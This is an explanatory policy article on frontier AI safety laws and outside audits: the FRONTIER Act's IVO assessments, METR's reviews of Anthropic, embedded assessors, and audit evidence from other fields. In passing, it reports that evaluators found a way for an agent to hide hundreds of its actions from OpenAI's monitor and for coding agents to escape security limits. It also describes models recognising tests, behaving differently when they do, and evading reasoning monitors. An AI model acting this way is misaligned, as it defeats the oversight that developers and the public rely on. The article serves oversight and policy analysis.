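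Supporters reply that a published promise becomes enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its plan risked mainly embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own plan, even if no harm followed, or for making a materially false statement about its compliance. This is an improvement, but it helps most when a company's promises are specific.

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $15 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum cautions that the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, so a court could impose several in a single day. California's penalty clause also mentions only large developers, although smaller ones must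 report incidents too.

Lawmakers could keep company-written plans but set a minimum standard for them. A May 2026 New York bill would require the state to adopt such standards by July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements have the same purpose. Officials would then have to decide which precautions are good enough, a judgement that SB 53 leaves to the companies.

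SB 53 does not require an outside audit, so a case over a broken safety plan would probably have to start with an employee who works on safety risks, a journalist or the company's own admission. The law protects those employees if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

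## How a mandatory audit works

California relies on employees, journalists and the companies to reveal when a company breaks its safety plan. A mandatory audit adds a regular check by an outsider who can read the company's internal records. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to undergo one. Illinois has enacted a requirement that starts in 2028. The most detailed federal proposal is in the FRONTIER Act, which has been before the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July.

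The bill separates a compliance audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, from an adequacy assessment, which checks whether the plan and precautions are good enough. Only a government-licensed private firm, called an independent verification organization (IVO), could carry out the adequacy assessment.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have it | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
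| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer | The developer, from firms with a licence |
| Who pays | The developer; the fee cannot depend on the result | The developer, presumably; regulations would set the conflict rules |
| Standard | The developer's own safety plan | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Frequency | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | The Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy |
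| Duty to alert the government | None | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk |

### The yearly compliance audit

Birch, the invented software group in the bill's middle tier, would have to publish its safety plan and hire an auditor by the same deadline, one year after the Act became law. The auditor would therefore have little conduct to examine in the first audit.

Birch chooses and pays the auditor. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and Birch cannot tie the fee to the result. The auditor needs no licence, but it must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. The bill does not define a financial interest, so a firm that also sold Birch consulting services might argue that it had none, even though the consulting income would give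 it a reason to please Birch.

The auditor may see any records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents that Birch has published with redactions. Birch may make the auditor read files on its premises, limit note-taking and forbid copies. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence if Birch later disputed a finding.

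The report must state whether Birch "substantially complied" with its plan. It must describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and examine internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, Birch must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who have opted in. A separate clause requires developers to give the Under Secretary the full version of anything they redact. The attorney general has no equivalent right to the full audit report.

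The auditor cannot fine Birch and has no duty to report a violation to officials. But failing to follow a published plan would be unlawful. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasted, and a court order to end it. Birch would be paying for an audit that might produce evidence against it, and would then publish that evidence. This gives Birch a reason to write a vague plan and pick a lenient auditor. The government's minimum requirements should limit how vague the plan can be, but little in this part of the bill would prevent Birch from picking a lenient auditor.

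### The assessment by a licensed IVO

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. A firm applying for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and measures, how it would prescribe corrections and keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding the firm independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate.

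Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this arrangement because detailed technical standards would quickly become outdated if written into the statute. In support of the June draft, Lori Trahan's office (2026) similarly argued that private firms are more agile than a federal regulator. The government would still need enough expertise to judge the firms' methods. The bill creates the office responsible for this work in a single line of its definitions, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

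The assessments would also start late. Suppose the Act became law on 1 March 2027 and the first IVO with room for clients received its licence that December. Cedar, the invented laboratory in the top tier, would then have until December 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029.

Cedar would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. Its security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

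In a routine assessment, the IVO would send its report, with any recommended corrections, to Cedar and the Under Secretary on day 0. By day 14 Cedar would tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give Cedar a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30 Cedar would have to send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. Cedar would not have to publish the opinion, so the public could learn what the IVO recommended without learning whether it thought Cedar's response was adequate.

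Between its six-monthly reports, an IVO would have to file a supplementary report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, perhaps because the model has changed. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check whether another reviewer would reach the same result.

### Weighing benefits against risk

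The IVO would judge whether Cedar had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, this means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One natural reading compares two totals:

sum of (probability × value) for each benefit > sum of (probability × cost) for each catastrophe

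Suppose a model has a 90% chance of producing $50 billion in benefits, so its expected benefit is $45 billion. If its safeguards leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. The expected benefit and loss are equal at about 1 in 222. An IVO that put the chance at 1 in 150 and another that put it at 1 in 300 would reach opposite conclusions, and nobody has enough data on past disasters to show which was right.

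The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the expected benefits were $450 billion, the same model could carry a 4% chance of the $10 trillion disaster and still pass. If the benefits already outweighed the risk, the standard as worded would not require Cedar to add a cheap safeguard that halved it. The definition also leaves unclear whether the developer's own profits count as benefits, and whether it matters that the people who benefit are not the people at risk.

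Some balance of this kind is hard to avoid, because no safeguard eliminates the risk. The Under Secretary could make the test stricter in practice through the minimum requirements for assessments, for instance by telling IVOs how to handle uncertain probabilities. As the bill stands, much would depend on each IVO's methods, and therefore on which firms received licences.

### What follows a bad finding

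If an IVO determines that a model falls short of the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order against the model. Separately, the July bill gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days in the June draft.

The consequences are weaker when the danger is serious but not imminent. Cedar must respond to each report, but the bill does not expressly require it to accept any recommendation. The fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply if Cedar fails to hire an IVO, refuses it access, misses a required response, ignores an order for an extra assessment or misleads the government. They do not clearly apply if Cedar rejects a recommendation to strengthen its safeguards. The Under Secretary's regulations might make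 some corrections mandatory, but Congress could make the fines clearly apply by adding refusal to the list of violations.

The fines would be large for a company near the bottom of the top tier. A developer that had just passed $5 billion in revenue over three years would owe $365 million for a year-long violation, about 22% of its average annual revenue. The fines would matter less to a company earning many times as much, because the maximum does not rise with revenue.

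### Conflicts of interest and losing a licence

The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their IVOs, so IVOs depend on the companies they review. Because the top tier would probably contain only a few companies, losing one client could cost an IVO a large part of its income. The bill leaves most of the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to regulations, which must cover IVOs' funding sources and the industry ties of their leaders and staff.

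The stronger protection is the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it after finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work.
- A change has compromised its independence.
- A model it verified fails the benefit-against-risk standard.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
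- It has failed to meet its other duties under the Act.

An IVO can avoid the fourth ground by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a commercial reason to record bad news. But the threat works only if somebody else discovers the failure, so it depends on the government ordering repeat assessments.

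The bill makes IVOs immune from claims over losses when a catastrophic risk materialises, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO whose careless report preceded a billion-dollar loss of property would owe nothing. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, action against its licence is almost the only penalty an IVO would face for negligence. The bill forbids IVOs to make material misrepresentations, but its list of fines covers only developers.

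### Other versions of the audit

| Measure | Outside check | Who may perform it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit | Independent third party | Enacted; audits start 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly compliance audit, plus adequacy assessments for the top tier | Third party for audits; licensed IVO for assessments | Bill in committee, under revision |
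| Great American AI Act | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Licensed IVO | June draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation of the company and its models | Registered evaluator | Draft, under revision |
| New York amendment | Compliance with the safety plan | Third-party verifier | Bill |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluation of the model | Qualified outside evaluator, with exceptions | In operation for companies that signed |

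Illinois was the first state to require a yearly audit. California and New York had already passed transparency and reporting rules without one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois requirement applies to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must publish redacted reports (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The safety plans and audits both start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

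California's SB 53 also once included independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the final law for having no systematic way to verify compliance. When Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July 2026, Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in California's or New York's law. A bill in the New York State Senate would add one, requiring developers to hire an unaffiliated verifier.

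The FRONTIER Act's sponsors began with a simpler but more demanding design. Under their June draft, IVOs licensed by CAISI's director would have checked both compliance and adequacy for every large developer twice a year, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. The July bill kept IVOs only for the top tier. Birch would have had two reviews a year by licensed IVOs under the June draft, but would have one audit a year by an unlicensed auditor under the bill.

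The design may change again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's rewrite would extend audits to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would use outside evaluators but not license them. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. On CNA's account, an evaluator that spotted an imminent danger in the second week of a three-month review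 could therefore wait until the review was over to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the IVO determines that the risk exists.

In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most advanced models. The Code makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and for a company that searches early but cannot find a suitable evaluator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample plan for a hypothetical developer, includes independent external assessors in its monitoring after release. These are evaluations of models, and the Code does not require an outside audit of whether the company followed its safety plan. The AI Act separately lets the Commission appoint its own choice of independent experts to evaluate a model.

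Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has proposed auditing models before release. Under the FRONTIER Act, reviews follow a calendar, and a developer can launch a model without an IVO's approval. The case for an audit before release is strongest for open-weight models. A supplementary report a few weeks after launch could still lead to better safeguards for a hosted model, but it would come too late for an open-weight one.

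### Support and objections

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that auditing was one of the few ideas supported by both large developers and safety advocates. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act and had already included third-party audits in its June blueprint for a federal framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Developers may support audits partly because a compliance audit requires little of a company that already follows its plan, and a federal law could replace several state ones.

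Supporters outside the companies care more about the adequacy assessment. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO idea and takes no corporate donations, welcomed the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

Trade groups object mainly to the costs and the lack of agreed standards. In Illinois they also warned about liability and the effect on open-source work. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion, but that figure comes mostly from added tax revenue from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. It does not measure the cost of an audit. The FRONTIER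 Act would require audits only from companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so the small-business argument barely applies to this part of the bill.

Schruers's other objection is harder to answer. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he said lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards, and he suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly criticized OpenAI's blueprint for relying on audit methods that do not yet exist. It suggested that government-run assessments might be quicker to set up and more independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would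 hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The lack of standards matters much less for a compliance audit, where the safety plan is the standard, than for an IVO judging whether benefits outweigh risk.

Safety groups worry more about auditors competing for developers' business. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that without licences, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock's objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors, who would need no licence either, though the act's top tier would also have licensed IVOs.

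Bullock saw improvements in Anthropic's draft, which makes clear that auditors work on a continuing basis and gives them better access to information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces comments in which Bullock also partly defended the draft's weak rulemaking powers, arguing that a president hostile to one AI company could abuse strong ones. The FRONTIER Act carries that risk because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who grants and revokes licences. Leaving evaluators without any standards would reduce the risk but has serious drawbacks. Congress could instead set evaluators' basic qualifications in the statute and let courts review licensing decisions.

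Anthropic's June framework went further than its draft bill. It proposed exploring licences, pooled funding so that evaluators wouldn't depend on one developer, and government ratings of evaluators, with highly rated evaluators randomly assigned to developers in high-stakes cases. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said proposals on evaluator requirements would follow and that the company was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping". His full reply appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

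Random assignment would deal with the conflict more directly than the FRONTIER Act's rules on financial interests, since an auditor could not win work by being lenient, but it would need enough qualified firms. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, told the December panel that legislators there were considering whether to require audits and how to handle companies that select and pay their own auditors.

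An auditor also depends on people inside the company, because it can only request records that it knows or suspects exist. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. The bill lets members of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, but an employee who knew only that managers had withheld a test result from the IVO might have no incident to report.

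## What outside reviews of AI companies have shown

There are no compulsory audits of frontier developers to study yet, so the evidence on what audits can establish comes from reviews that AI companies accepted voluntarily and from compulsory audits in other fields. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, has produced most of the public findings about AI companies. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although the companies give it access and free use of their models.

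### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the catastrophic risks of its own models as of 15 July. It rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. The rating rests on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

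*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of that section's argument in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. Its comments led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions.

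The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A finding that depends on limited ability no longer applies once a more capable model arrives, whereas safeguards that keep one model safe may also work on the next.

METR agreed with the rating but did not think Anthropic had proved it. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

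In February, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR saw additional non-public material, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. In May, METR published both the original review and an updated one, and explained that Anthropic planned to change the public text in response. Voluntary reviews can therefore get a company to correct what it publishes, though METR could not have forced the change.

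### The November assessment and its redactions

From 12 August to 29 October, METR then carried out a much deeper review of whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build a better successor, dangerous abilities could appear faster than companies or governments can prepare for them. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and its own forecasts.

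METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

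That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, with changes such as hiring accounting for the rest. Staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work does not speed up model improvement by the same amount, partly because researchers still have to wait for training runs.

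Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for hiding research techniques, but a weaker one for hiding the size of the speed-up, since competitors could not reproduce it from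 that figure alone.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure seemed plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because Anthropic was using a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold.

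### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor works inside the company with access like an employee's, and does not have to wait for the company to send documents. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such assessors. Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine how models work.

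| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Access close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | A separate agreed scope for each assessor |
| Veto over findings | None | None; assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined; METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it hides | OpenAI may remove confidential information |
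| Delay | None mentioned in CNA's account of the terms | OpenAI may request one |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms at Anthropic. They are better for the public than the terms of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, which now include the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

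OpenAI's arrangement brings in a wider range of skills, but an assessor may be unable to follow a problem beyond the agreed scope. The right to request a delay could also matter if a finding concerns a model about to go on sale. Under both arrangements the company decides what to redact, so the public can learn of a dispute over a redaction without learning who was right.

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI gave close access to one researcher each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, who tested the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security limits and act with their users' full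 permissions. OpenAI patched the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, with no right to know whether OpenAI had redacted any of it.

Preparing for a review can also turn up problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion that the company's staff found in August while gathering records for METR. It was in a set of test runs that Anthropic's July search for intrusions had missed and that METR had not yet examined. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

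### Compulsory audits in hiring and on online platforms

All of these reviews depended on a company's consent. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, instead makes audits mandatory for employers who rely heavily on software to screen job applicants. They must commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75.

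*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined how many employers had complied with New York City's Local Law 144. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered, so outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption. An employer with poor audit results has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, because publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination.

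Official checks did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city agency had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. A law that depends on complaints from job applicants works badly when they don't know that software has assessed them.

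Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem because regulators can list the few developers above a compute or revenue threshold and would easily notice a missing audit. But the comptroller's findings suggest that a regulator unable to judge the audits it receives may accept almost any of them.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more demanding. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks each of the platform's duties, including its work on risks such as illegal content, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform then has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain why it will not. An auditing firm cannot take the job if it has sold the platform related consulting services in the previous 12 months, and cannot keep it for more than ten years in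 a row.

The first reports, covering 19 services, appeared in late 2024. Large accounting firms did most of the work and reported faults as well as successes, so the requirement produced real audits, whereas New York City's produced almost none. But the law requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks" without defining how much reduction is enough, and auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks the platforms had supplied. Daphne Keller, a platform-regulation scholar at Stanford, argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits push companies towards whatever they can count and document, even where that is a poor guide to good decisions.

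The EU's best-known case under the law also began without the audits. The European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. This suggests yearly audits work best as a supplement to a regulator that can investigate on its own.

### Auditors who depend on the company

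In all of these systems, the company being audited chooses the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a randomised trial that tested what happens when it does not. The trial took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report them to the state regulator.

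The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. About half kept the usual system, in which they chose and paid their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

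Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditing firms that worked in both groups were more honest in the reformed one, so the change did not come simply from better firms. Factories in the reformed group also reduced their pollution, which suggests that they had not previously expected honest reports to reach the regulator.

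The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. It also measured smoke, which has a legal limit and which another engineer could check the same week. Part of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way, because a second evaluator can repeat a test of a model, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials order a second assessment. But there is no similar measurement for judging whether senior staff take safety seriously. The trial strongly supports ending the company's choice of auditor, but gives weaker support to the idea that this alone would make AI audits accurate.

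METR takes no fee, so its dependence on AI companies is unusual. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR still cannot check Anthropic because its staff are too few and too close to the industry, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that accountants' independence rules, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw.

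METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May, October and November, which a captured reviewer would probably have softened. This partly answers the criticism, though nobody can say whether a reviewer without those ties would have gone further. The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners represent a regulator, and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

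A law could give assessors a right of access, as the FRONTIER Act would, so that a company could not end a review it disliked. A regulator could also assign assessors and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. In the meantime, METR has asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. These steps would make it visible if a company stopped cooperating, but would not prevent it from doing so.

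### Too few qualified reviewers

The November assessment amounted to about 27 weeks of one person's work. In its wider search for intrusions, Anthropic used its own Claude model to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged, which six people cannot repeat by hand. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team of this size would spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents, and that the number of embedded staff should grow with the models' abilities.

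Adding outside evaluators does little to inform the public if they need permission to publish. Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. OpenAI has divided the work among four assessors. METR is on both companies' lists, which suggests that few groups can do this work.

Government funding for training and salaries could increase the supply of reviewers over several years. Narrowing the scope of reviews is a faster remedy. The two researchers in the OpenAI pilot found serious flaws in three weeks because they examined one monitoring system instead of judging the whole company.

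### No agreed pass mark

New York City's law requires an audit but sets no minimum result, so an employer whose software selects half as many women as men can comply by publishing the figure. Outside reviews of AI companies have a similar problem. In July 2025 the nonprofits Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both rated Anthropic highest among the leading developers. The Future of Life Institute gave it a C+ and SaferAI gave it 35 out of 100, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). A regulator could not tell from either score whether the company was safe enough.

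In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that it is premature to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of an AI system, because researchers have no settled way to measure that risk and companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside groups to investigate important questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors could then learn which precautions work, independent scientists could help set standards, and readers could spot a weak or overly friendly evaluator.

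Her example is METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which she thinks gave readers nearly enough information to interpret the events as well as she could. METR itself says the November assessment did not meet the same standard, probably because the two reviews covered different subjects. OpenAI had little commercial reason to hide how its agents carried out an attack that was already public, but Anthropic's research methods are among its most valuable secrets.

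Publishing evidence is therefore a good way to build standards for incidents and safeguards, but it works poorly for questions that touch on research speed. On those questions, assessors could send the unredacted evidence to a government office able to judge it. The minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act would also give auditors a firmer standard than a company's own definitions. Neither remedy would determine how much risk is acceptable, which is a political decision for legislatures rather than auditors.

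### Models that recognise a test

AI models can show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are probably being tested, and they may behave differently as a result. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get good safety scores but could still behave badly in ordinary use. Anthropic's August report lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

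The problem of models recognising tests seems to be growing. In a system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest leading model, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which weakens one way an assessor might detect that a model had recognised a test.

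Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes patterns of internal activity linked to the model's awareness of being tested. When researchers dampened these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This shows that awareness of being tested can distort a score and that examining a model's internals can reveal some of the distortion, though researchers may not have found every such pattern.

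Assessors can also rely less on tests and more on records of real work, which embedded staff can read. A model has less reason to suspect a test during an ordinary task. An audit that finds no misbehaviour in tests alone should therefore count for less than one that also examines records of use, especially when the model is good at recognising tests. However, these records can reveal harm only after a model has had the chance to cause it.

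### Findings that the next model overtakes

METR published its review of the August risk report 97 days after the last date the report covered. In that time, Anthropic kept training new models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones that METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. Their training finished between July and October. METR's finding about the July models did not automatically apply to Models 3 and 4.

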